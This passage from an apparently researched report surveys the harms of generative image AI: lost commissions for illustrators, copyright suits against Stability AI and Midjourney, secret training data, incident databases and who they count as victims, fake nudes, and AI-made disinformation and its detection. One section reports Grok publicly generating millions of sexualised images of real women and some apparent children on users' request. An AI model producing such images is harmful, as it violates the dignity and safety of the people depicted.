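People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, and an illustrator seldom learns why a client didn't hire them. Market studies avoid both problems. For *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed more than a million job advertisements on a freelancing website. They compared types of work that AI can do with types that depend on manual skills, before and after the new tools came out. Advertisements for image work fell by 17% relative to the manual jobs. This is better evidence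 of cause than the surveys, but it covers one website up to mid-2023, when the generators were much worse than they are now.

None of this evidence shows that training on an artist's own pictures caused her to lose commissions. Clients switch to a generator because its pictures are cheap and good enough, and those pictures would be nearly as good if the model hadn't been trained on hers. Adobe says it trained its Firefly models on licensed and public-domain pictures, yet Firefly competes with illustrators too. If every developer had to buy licences, artists might receive a fee, but they wouldn't necessarily regain lost commissions.

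### Three lawsuits over pictures

Artists and companies have taken these grievances to court mainly as copyright claims.

| Case | What the claimants must prove | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (England) | The model is an "infringing copy", and Stability dealt in it while knowing this or having reason to | On appeal |
| Andersen v. Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway (California) | The artists own the works and the companies copied them; to sue as a class, their claims must have enough in common | Main hearing on 29 September 2027, no trial date |
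| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney (California) | Midjourney copied their films and characters; for one claim, it is also liable for copying by its users | Exchange of evidence |

Stability acknowledged that LAION-5B contained pictures with the watermark of Getty, a picture agency, according to Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI*. But Getty abandoned its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, insisted that her order make the circumstances clear so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on training. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that developers can avoid British copyright law by training abroad.

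Getty's remaining argument was that Stability had brought an infringing copy into Britain by offering the model for download. Smith accepted that a copy needn't be a physical object (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but she found that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted by Mondaq). She thought reasonable lawyers might disagree and allowed an appeal, which Getty took to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

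Smith's finding is in tension with the 109 copies that Carlini and colleagues extracted. One could reply that almost all training pictures leave nothing recoverable, or that being able to produce a copy differs from storing one. But a week after her judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics because they could reproduce them.

Getty did win a narrow victory on trade marks, because some generated pictures carried versions of its watermark. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), Getty says the judgment confirms that the model's provider, not the user, is responsible for those watermarks. That matters for sorting harms by stakeholder, but Getty won as the owner of the brand, and the photographers whose pictures it sells gain nothing directly.

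In the American cases the companies can argue fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The studies of lost income could become important for the last factor. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material. But the court stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

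The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued in January 2023. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the delay announced in September was the second that year. The artists still have copyright claims against all four defendant companies and a claim against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, a trade mark law that also covers false endorsement. The hearing will take place nearly five years after they sued, when the models they complained about will be long out of date.

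The studios have a simpler task because characters such as Darth Vader are easy to recognise. Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted characters is fair use. Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026) reports that the company also wants the studios' records of their own AI use, to show that they privately do what they are suing over. The dispute about users' copying depends on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios say they can still sue a company that deliberately promotes infringement. A court had not decided the point by mid-October.

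### The photographer's claim and the baker's

If the claimants won all three cases, the money would go to a picture agency, some artists and several film studios, and the baker in Porto would get nothing. The photographer, who owns the copyright, could even license the portrait for training against the baker's wishes, unless the two had agreed otherwise or another law prevented it.

Copyright is also easier to use. The photographer has to show that the picture is hers and that someone copied it. She doesn't have to prove that it embarrassed her or that anyone recognised the style. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone deliberately infringed, which makes it worthwhile for lawyers to represent a group of artists. The baker would have to rely on privacy law, data protection law or rights in her likeness, which vary between countries and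 usually apply only if people can identify her.

Who can sue for copying depends on who held the camera and has little to do with who suffers more. A sex worker who films herself and sells the pictures can sue. If a studio filmed the same scene, the studio can sue and she probably can't.

Owning the rights doesn't guarantee a photographer much control either. In June 2026 Getty announced an agreement that lets OpenAI display Getty's pictures. In *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) asks what such deals mean for the fair treatment of artists, whose interests may differ from the agency's.

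### When developers keep their data secret

Because LAION published LAION-5B, researchers could audit it and Getty could show that it contained Getty watermarks. Most leading developers don't disclose their training data, so an audit of LAION-5B can't show whether they removed the abuse images, passports and family photographs or collected more of them.

Secrecy about training data weakens research even on models that outsiders can test. Carlini and colleagues recovered pictures from Imagen but couldn't print them beside the originals because Google had not released the training set. Friedrich and colleagues found that 17 openly released models had become less safe between 2022 and early 2026, by about 6 percentage points a year on their prompts. They couldn't tell whether the training data caused the decline because the developers had used private datasets and different methods.

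Researchers can try to infer whether a particular picture was in a training set, which is called membership inference. A model usually predicts the noise in a picture more accurately if it trained on that picture, so an unusually small error is a clue. A small error can also mean that the noise in that picture is easy to predict. The method requires access to the model's errors, which a website that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide.

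Lawsuits can force companies to disclose training data. In September 2026 a judge approved an arrangement under which Midjourney will copy all the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, into storage controlled by lawyers for the studios suing it. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), a named person must also swear that Midjourney has left nothing out. This could be the most complete audit of a commercial image generator so far, but it is for the studios' lawyers and experts, who will be looking for copyrighted characters such as Bart Simpson rather than personal data such as passports.

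Few people can afford to go that far. According to BusinessCloud, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, and that the lack of transparency rules made it hard even for a firm of its size to protect its pictures. The photographer in Porto would find out that her portraits had been used only if a generator reproduced one and she happened to see it.

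## Records of real incidents and who was harmed

An incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The photographer in Porto won't appear in one unless she finds out what happened to her portraits and tells somebody. But these databases have an advantage over audits and panels because they record what happened to people in ordinary life rather than in a study.

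### How a news story becomes an incident

Most research draws on three collections of incident records. People submit news stories and other documents to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, and editors check them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the third, which is almost entirely automatic.

Editors of the AI Incident Database treat a news article as a report and the event it describes as an incident, so ten articles about one fake picture count as one incident. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, actual harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge the system's part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the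 same way without it.

These rules exclude much of the evidence on bias. A study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events goes into a separate category called "issues", and so does a deceptive picture that nobody has used outside a laboratory. An audit could therefore show that a generator depicts nearly all engineers as men, and the finding would not count as an incident. The guide also tells editors not to create a separate record for every picture in a campaign, so one incident may involve any number of pictures.

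The OECD's system draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models identify events involving actual harm (incidents) or possible harm (hazards), and another model uses the three top-ranked articles to identify who was affected. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a long court case could be counted more than once.

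*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three collections into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. The researchers used two language models to label the incidents and measured how well the models agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Across several runs, agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on the kind of harm, 0.76 to 0.83 on who was harmed, and 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system, so the stakeholder labels are less reliable than the harm labels.

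*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that editors often rated the severity of the same incident differently because the reports left out so much.

### 499 incidents involving generative AI

Li and colleagues used the two collections that human editors check and kept only the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Text systems accounted for 219, image systems for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49. The other 62 involved more than one kind of output.

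Two of the researchers read each incident and recorded up to two harmed stakeholders, up to two harms and every contributing failure. After practising together on a tenth of the incidents, they coded the rest separately and discussed each disagreement until they settled it. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered, they assumed someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, the researchers coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

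They divided stakeholders by whether they had chosen to interact with the system:

| Stakeholder type | Interacts with the system? | Closest roles in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual end user | Yes | User |
| Organisation as end user | Yes | User, sometimes deployer |
| Developer or deployer | Yes | Developer, deployer |
| Individual beyond the end user | No | Person depicted, data subject, data source, affected party |
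| Organisation beyond the end user | No | Affected party, such as a magazine flooded with generated submissions |
| Community | No | A group with something in common, such as visual artists |
| Society | No | The public and its institutions |

Li and Bickersteth, in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, illustrate the coding with a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They list two failures (the invented cases and the lawyer's improper use of the tool) and two victims (the lawyer, an end user, and the client, an "individual beyond the end user"). They give the client's label to people whose YouTube videos OpenAI had used for training, and it would also apply to a woman in a fake nude. Bird and colleagues' typology does separate the people behind the training pictures from other affected parties.

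Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system. In Li and colleagues' category of harms to autonomy, which includes impersonation and the loss of rights in one's work or likeness, all but one of the harms fell on people or organisations other than the end user. Malicious use was the most common failure, contributing to 198 incidents (40%). It was also the most common failure for every kind of output except text, where invented facts were prominent. Problems with collecting training data contributed to 86 incidents.

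The counts of individual harms look very different from the list that Bird and colleagues drew from research papers:

| Harm | Incidents (of 499) | Related rows in Bird and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | Reproduction of a likeness |
| Political manipulation | 95 | Social and political instability |
| Loss of copyright or rights in a likeness | 69 | Copyright infringement |
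| Loss of money or earnings | 52 | Fraud and scams |
| Sexualisation | 46 | Sexual images |
| Stereotyping | 12 | Six rows on bias |
| Job loss | 1 | Job replacement, lost work for creatives |

Researchers have tested image generators for stereotyping more than for any other harm, but it appears in only 12 incidents. Job loss appears in one, although many illustrators say they have lost work. Li and colleagues thought it too speculative to count a copyright dispute as evidence that artists would later lose their livelihoods.

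These figures cover all generative systems. Li and colleagues don't break down who was harmed in the 93 image incidents, but they published their coding, so another researcher could. An image-only table would probably show even fewer harmed users, because the failure that most often hurt users was invented facts, which are mainly a problem with text.

One coding rule may have exaggerated the result. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept the most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected. They would therefore tend to drop a small harm to one user when society was also harmed. But the rule can hardly explain a category in which all but one of the harms fell on outsiders.

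Li and colleagues think the pattern weakens an ordinary check on risky technology. People who choose a product for its benefits normally accept some of the danger too, which gives them a reason to demand a safer one. A man who makes a fake nude of a coworker takes almost no risk himself, and the image he wants is what harms her, so he has no reason to complain to the company.

### Why other studies found different victims

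Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024). They analysed 639 reports about AI systems of every kind and found that the vast majority of incidents had harmed the person interacting with the system. Most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems. They point out that Hutiri and colleagues also found that most victims of speech generators were outsiders.

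The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI, and many of its incidents are car crashes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents from the database and found that 174 had harmed users of systems that a large technology company had both built and deployed. Of these, 41 were Tesla crashes, and many others involved social media feeds.

Richards and colleagues found harm to the public in 39% of all 962 incidents, to users in 35% and to vulnerable people in 34%. The figures overlap because one incident can harm several groups and one person can belong to more than one. Richards and colleagues use "public" to mean people harmed while doing something they can't reasonably avoid, such as walking down a street or applying to a government office. They call someone who meets an AI system while doing something more optional, like applying for a job or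 shopping, a "participant". That label also covers customers of Adobe's stock picture library who unknowingly used generated pictures that misrepresented reality.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses 816 annotations that experts made of AIAAIC incidents over four weeks in spring 2024. Some incidents have more than one annotation, so the data cover fewer than 816 incidents. In the category of human rights and civil liberties, the experts assigned 40 harms to vulnerable groups and 39 to users. Puzzlingly, they assigned none or almost none to "subjects" in nearly every category.

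The definitions explain much of this. Subjects are people whom a system targets and who have little control over it, such as patients, students, employees and immigrants. But the definitions list visa applicants and job applicants as users, and put women, children and ethnic minorities in a separate category. An expert reading about an immigrant woman whom an algorithm had treated unfairly could choose any of the three categories, and seldom chose "subject".

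Applying the definitions to the same people gives roughly these labels:

| Person harmed | Li and colleagues | Richards and colleagues | Vei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver whose self-steering car crashes | End user | User | User |
| A woman whose visa application software rejects | Individual beyond the end user | Public | User |
| A schoolgirl in a fake nude made by classmates | Individual beyond the end user | Public and vulnerable individual | Vulnerable group or subject |

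The two teams differ on whether the visa applicant is a user. For Li and colleagues, the end user would be the official who runs the software, while Vei and colleagues count the applicant as a user because she knowingly interacts with it. This difference affects their results for harms to autonomy, a category both teams took from a list by Gavin Abercrombie and others. In Vei and colleagues' results, users are the largest group of victims in that category, with 29 annotations, followed by artists with 15. Li and colleagues find that the victims are outsiders, with one exception.

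The labels also affect how Vei and colleagues decide which harms are most urgent. They rank the nine stakeholder groups by how severe harm to each would be, then calculate a score for each category of harm. With straight lines between the points on their curve, the score comes to

score = (average rank of those harmed − ½) ÷ 9

A category that harmed only the top-ranked group would score (9 − ½) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.94. A category that harmed only the middle group would score 0.5, as would one that harmed the top and bottom groups equally. A harm split between two groups can therefore score the same as a harm to one group, although Vei and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how concentrated a harm is. Political and physical harms scored highest. Moving subjects from the bottom of the ranking to the top would by itself change the scores little, because the experts rarely used the label "subject".

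The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they include different technologies and use the word "user" for different people. Velázquez and colleagues also had a language model assign the labels, while Li and colleagues did it by hand, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between those two studies is real.

The mix of incidents has also changed. By mid-2025, deepfakes made up 17.2% of all incidents in the AI Incident Database but almost a third of those reported each year since the start of 2023, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline* now attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. Repeating Velázquez and colleagues' study today with the same definitions would probably reveal more victims who had never used the system.

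### Fake nudes of real people

Most of the 46 sexualisation incidents involve *nonconsensual intimate imagery*, which here means generated sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without consent. Making one takes little more than an ordinary photograph of the victim. Some people use their own computer to run an openly released model that others have fine-tuned for sexual content. Uploading the photograph to a website or app that runs such a model is probably more common and takes no technical skill. Others use ordinary photo-editing services whose filters are too weak to stop them.

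When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make a fake nude, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. They suspect that most websites offering these tools also use open models, but the evidence is incomplete because the sites rarely disclose their models. Li and colleagues also cite Cassidy Gibson and others, who found that many of these tools don't mention the age or consent of the person in the photograph.

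Databases can't show how common the abuse is. Surveys give a better idea:

- Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% said they had done it to someone else.
- Thorn, an American child protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in 2024. About 6% said somebody had made a fake nude of them, and about one in eight knew a victim.
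- UNICEF announced in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had reported sexual fakes of themselves in the past year. In some of the countries this was one child in 25.

If Umbach and colleagues' rate held in a city with a million adults, 22,000 of them would be victims, while Li and colleagues' whole collection has 46 incidents of sexualisation.

The survey figures have errors in both directions. A victim who never saw the picture can't report it, so the true rate may be higher. But only 2.2% of people answered yes, so a few careless answers could inflate the rate considerably. If one respondent in a hundred ticked yes by mistake, nearly half of the apparent victims would not be victims.

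Much of what researchers know about the effects comes from victims of image-based abuse in general. Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 of them in Britain, Australia and New Zealand for *"It's Torture for the Soul"* (2021). Many described a break between their lives before and after the abuse, and a lasting fear that the pictures would turn up again. Most of these cases involved real photographs. A fake may be easier to disown, but the person in it still has to face colleagues or classmates who have seen it. She also can't prevent another one by being careful about which pictures she takes.

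Richards and colleagues closely follow a 2023 case in which boys at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, were accused of circulating fake nudes of girls at the school. Some students and staff said they had seen the pictures in private chats, but the police couldn't recover any, which made it hard to find out who was responsible. Parents wrote to one another, held meetings and pressed the school to act. The case drew attention from legislators and from newspapers as far away as Britain.

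In 9.4% of the 962 incidents, nobody had identified the developer or the deployer, and about 80% of those incidents involved deepfakes. They made up 29% of the incidents with a recorded response, although the responses came from parents, politicians and other outsiders. Across the whole database, only five reports documented a proper public response that a developer or deployer had offered on its own initiative.

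### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In late December 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress women in photographs. xAI (now SpaceXAI), which ran both Grok and X, had just made pictures on X easier to edit. Users replied to women's photographs and asked Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly under the original photograph, where the woman and her followers could see them.

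Grok posted its pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them, which they can't do for a private app. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* counted 4.4 million pictures over nine days and classed at least 1.8 million as sexualised images of women.

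| Count | All pictures | Sexualised pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 11 days | 4.6 million | 3 million, of anyone | 65% |
| *The New York Times*, 9 days | 4.4 million | At least 1.8 million, of women | 41% |

The campaign group included men and children, which accounts for part of the gap. Its estimate for children rests on about 100 pictures in the sample:

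20,000 × 23,000 ÷ 4,600,000 = 100

A count of 100 has a margin of error of about 20 either way from chance alone, so the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 18,000 to 28,000. None of these figures is the number of victims, because some pictures showed invented people or users who had asked for pictures of themselves, and one woman might appear in hundreds.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this turned the abuse into a paid feature. Five days later the company announced that it would stop Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothes. By then several governments had acted:

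| Date in 2026 | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | The governments blocked Grok |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X |
| 14–16 January | California | The attorney general opened an investigation and then demanded that xAI stop |
| 26 January | European Union | The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X |
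| 3 February | France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider inquiry |
| 17 February | Ireland | The data protection authority opened an inquiry into X |

The two Asian governments acted fastest by blocking the chatbot, but a block also cuts off people who use it harmlessly. Both countries lifted their blocks within about three weeks after the company promised safeguards. An investigation takes longer and can cost the company more. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Ofcom can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6%.

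The Grok episode complicates the case against open models because Grok was a closed service. xAI could have refused the requests from the start. It could also change the service for everyone in a day, unlike the developer of a published model. Regulators knew whom to pursue because one company developed the model, deployed it and owned the site where the pictures spread. In Westfield, the police had only teenagers and an unidentified app to pursue.

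Editors could reasonably file the whole episode as one incident under the AI Incident Database's rules, with separate records for a few victims with well-documented cases. A simple count of incidents might then give the three million pictures about as much weight as the handful in Westfield.

### Harms that don't reach the databases

Reporters prefer events that are surprising or easy to explain. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfakes and under-reports system design problems, which companies can usually keep private. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, 2% of reported incidents happened before deployment. Training images are collected before deployment, so harms to data sources and data subjects may seldom be counted as incidents until somebody sues.

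Slow harms are also harder to record. AIAAIC defines an incident partly as a "sudden" event, but an illustrator who gets slightly fewer commissions every month has no such event to report. Li and colleagues add that slow harms may also affect users. Someone who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, or stops practising a skill, is unlikely to make the news, so a fuller record might show more harm to users than their data does.

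Who contributes to the databases also affects what is in them. Most reports are in English. A few contributors to the AI Incident Database have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of these contributors told Richards and colleagues about searching for more articles on an incident until nothing new turned up or time ran out. Companies contribute very little. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of the companies involved, and the companies themselves had reported only 33.

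A victim of a fake nude usually has to make the abuse more public before it can become an incident in the AI Incident Database. In aviation, which inspired the database, official investigators examine a crash whether or not the press covers it. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out a victim's name when it adds nothing, but by then she, or someone close to her, has usually already spoken to a journalist, the police or a court. Many victims would rather tell no one. In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people said they would tell a parent if somebody made a fake nude of them, but only 34% of the roughly 70 actual victims had done so.

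## Evidence on disinformation and its audiences

Political manipulation was the second most common harm in the incidents Li and colleagues studied. But incident records mostly show that someone made a false picture and a reporter noticed, and rarely include how many people believed the picture or what they did next.

Researchers usually call a falsehood misinformation when the people spreading it believe it, and disinformation when they know it is false. In 2022 and 2023, many people expected image generators to produce large amounts of both. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) called a rise in misinformation "near-certain", and other commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Researchers also predicted harm more often than they measured it. In their table row on misleading harmful content, Bird and colleagues cite nine works that predict harm and two that observed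 it.

Testing a generator can't show how its images affect people or society. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) distinguishes what a system can produce, how people respond to it, and what happens to society as a whole. The quality of an image doesn't determine its effect, because a perfect picture of a riot may go unseen and a clumsy one may start a real riot.

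A false news picture also involves parties that Bird and colleagues' six groups don't cover well. The maker is a user and the audience are affected parties, but a social network that only carries the picture is neither a developer nor a deployer. Fact-checkers have to spend time checking it, and institutions such as newspapers and courts may lose credibility.

### Can people tell?

Experimenters usually show people a mix of photographs and generated pictures and ask which are which. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), participants judged 61.3% of the pictures correctly, and the best scored 73%. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers that more than 12,500 people gave in a Microsoft online quiz, and 62% were correct.

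These scores are similar, but other recent scores vary widely. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people scored 54% on deliberately difficult pictures, barely better than guessing. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people averaged 85.2% on portraits. Two thirds of those portraits were generated, so a participant who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67% on average.

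The choice of pictures probably explains much of the variation between studies in how well people detect generated images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of generated pictures and 74% of photographs, but their accuracy on individual generated pictures ranged from 32% to 99%. A study using only the hardest pictures would therefore report much lower accuracy than one using only the easiest.

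Accuracy also differs between viewers in ways that an average does not show. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's study, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among computer users, it fell by about 9 points. Women in their sixties who used phones scored 16 points below men of the same age. The computer group included few older people, so the comparison between devices is less certain than the decline on phones.

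All these participants knew that some of the pictures were fake. People scrolling through the news aren't looking for fakes, and most of the pictures they see are probably real. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 pictures in a woman's feed are generated, and she checks every one as accurately as the participants who scored 76% and 74%. She would catch 7.6 of the fakes, on average, and wrongly reject 26% of the 990 photographs, or about 257. The share of her rejected pictures that were really fake would be

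7.6 ÷ (7.6 + 257.4) ≈ 3%

Teaching people to be more suspicious could therefore do more damage to honest photographers than to people who make fakes.

### Detection software and who bears its errors

Microsoft's detector is right 95% of the time, according to TechSpot. If that rate held for both fakes and photographs, the detector would flag 9.5 of the 10 fakes in the same feed and 49.5 of the photographs. A platform that deleted everything it flagged would delete about five real photographs for each fake.

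Fact-checkers can also look for watermarks that developers put into generated pictures. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 pieces of content checked by Full Fact, a British charity. They found watermarks or written disclaimers in 36, including 13 with an invisible Google mark that only special software could detect. But visible glitches, such as a soldier with three hands, were the most common evidence, helping in 68 cases. Someone who runs an open model can avoid adding a watermark.

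Deepfake detectors may also work less well for some groups of people. A detector learns from examples of real and fake faces. If most of those examples show white people, as in one widely used training collection, it may mistake unfamiliar features in other faces for signs of fakery, or miss real signs. In 2021, Loc Trinh and Yan Liu tested three detectors on faces balanced by race and gender and found that error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups.

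Suppose a newspaper receives 200 genuine photographs of white protesters and 200 of Black protesters, and its detector wrongly flags 5% of the first set and 15% of the second. The paper would reject 10 pictures of white protesters and 30 of Black protesters. The cost of an error also depends on its direction:

| Error | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| The detector flags a real photograph | The photographer, the people shown, and readers who miss the news |
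| The detector passes a fake | The person depicted, and viewers who believe it |

Bird and colleagues class this bias as allocative harm, because some groups get less protection from the same tool. They add that people also tend to be better at detection when the faces are like their own. Communities cut off by sanctions or restricted networks may have no detection software at all.

### How much misinformation uses generated pictures

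The largest historical count is *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), for which 83 trained raters reviewed 135,838 English-language fact checks published up to November 2023. AI-generated images were rare until spring 2023, then quickly became almost as common as conventional photo editing. But the most common method throughout was to put a false caption on an image, often an unaltered one.

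The share of claims that relied on pictures kept falling after image generators arrived, as video became more popular. This suggests that some people used generated pictures in place of older kinds of fake, though Dufour and colleagues could count only what fact-checkers chose to examine. Fact-checkers were also unusually interested in generated pictures for a few months in early 2023, around the time a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral.

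More recent figures are higher. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that confirmed or suspected AI content appeared in 24% of checks by the charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Of the 112 items they studied, 46 were still images and 66 were videos. Full Fact was certain or almost certain that AI was involved in only 41% of the items, and counting just those would reduce the 24% to about 10%. Full Fact also chooses claims that seem worth checking, so neither figure measures AI's share of the misinformation that British people see.

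Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then assessed whether each item could do specific harm. They asked whether the claim was substantially false, whether enough people believed it for harm to follow, and whether those people had the means and motive to act on it. They judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause such harm. For example, a widely shared picture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro being led off a plane was fake, but American forces really had seized him.

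Popularity was a poor guide to danger, since at least 22 items had a million views or more and over half of those had little or no potential for specific harm. A picture of a "migrant mob" carrying axes in a Birmingham hospital was more worrying. Elon Musk shared it in February 2025, and it had more than 1.7 million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that it could contribute to unrest, but they did not trace any violence to it.

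Full Fact's sample contained no sexual fakes of public figures, although these are common in incident records. A count based on fact checks can therefore miss the depicted people who suffer most.

### The Pentagon explosion that didn't happen

On 22 May 2023, Twitter users shared a picture that seemed to show smoke rising from an explosion near the Pentagon. *Peccavi* (2025), a paper on watermarking, cites CNN's report that the picture was spread by accounts with "verified" badges, which Twitter had recently started selling. The local fire department said there had been no explosion. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The Associated Press attributed brief market "jitters" to the picture in a headline listed in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026).

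| Party | Part in the case |
|---|---|
| Maker | Unknown, so nobody could hold them responsible |
| Developer and deployer of the generator | Also unknown |
| Person depicted | None, because the picture showed a building |
| Audience | Frightened readers, and investors who sold during the dip |
| Platform | Twitter, whose paid badges made some of the accounts look reliable |
| Institutions | The Pentagon and the fire department, which had to deny the story |

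An investor who sold $10,000 of shares at the bottom would have lost about $30 compared with selling just before the dip. The buyer would have gained about as much when the price recovered. A movement of 0.3% is common on an ordinary trading day, so the main evidence that the picture caused the dip is the timing.

The row in Bird and colleagues' table that best fits this case, social and political instability, doesn't include Twitter, the only company that could have slowed the picture's spread. The generator's developer could have blocked the prompt, but a picture of smoke beside an office building isn't obviously harmful until someone adds the caption.

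### An altered picture of a real shooting

In January 2026, American security forces shot a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that a retired general who once led US Special Operations Command shared an AI-altered picture of the shooting. His post alone had more than 9 million views.

The picture in this case shows an identifiable person and a real event. Altering a picture can add details that no camera recorded, which is unfair to Pretti and the officers if viewers treat those details as evidence. A fact-checker who calls the picture fake also has to make clear that the shooting happened, because the correction could otherwise help anyone who wants to deny it.

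### Calling real evidence fake

The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty person gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. False accusations of fakery can also harm innocent people. In 2024, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris must be fake because her plane didn't reflect the people. The plane was angled away from them, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explains, and thousands of people had been there.

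In a 2024 study, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend, the support politicians gain by calling true stories false, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, then read a politician's response. Calling the story false won politicians more support than staying silent or apologising when the report was written, but mostly not when it was on video. The experiments didn't test still pictures, and people may trust video less now that generators can produce it.

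Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, doubt that the technology matters much here. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of a damaging recording of himself years before image generators became popular, and they think partisanship and prior trust decide whether such a denial works. That may be true of famous politicians, since most voters have already made up their minds about them, but it's less reassuring for an unknown witness with a single photograph.

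### Do labels help?

Laws that require labels on generated pictures rest partly on the hope that viewers will use the labels well. Viewers can learn from an "AI-generated" label how a picture was made, but not whether the claim attached to it is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of picture labels, therefore included generated pictures with true claims as well as false ones.

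*Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) tested several labels on about 7,600 Americans. All the labels made people less likely to believe the claims they accompanied, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* used a misleading text article. A disclaimer had no effect on people's reasoning, but correcting the article's content did. This suggests that a label is a poor substitute for a fact-checker who explains what is wrong.

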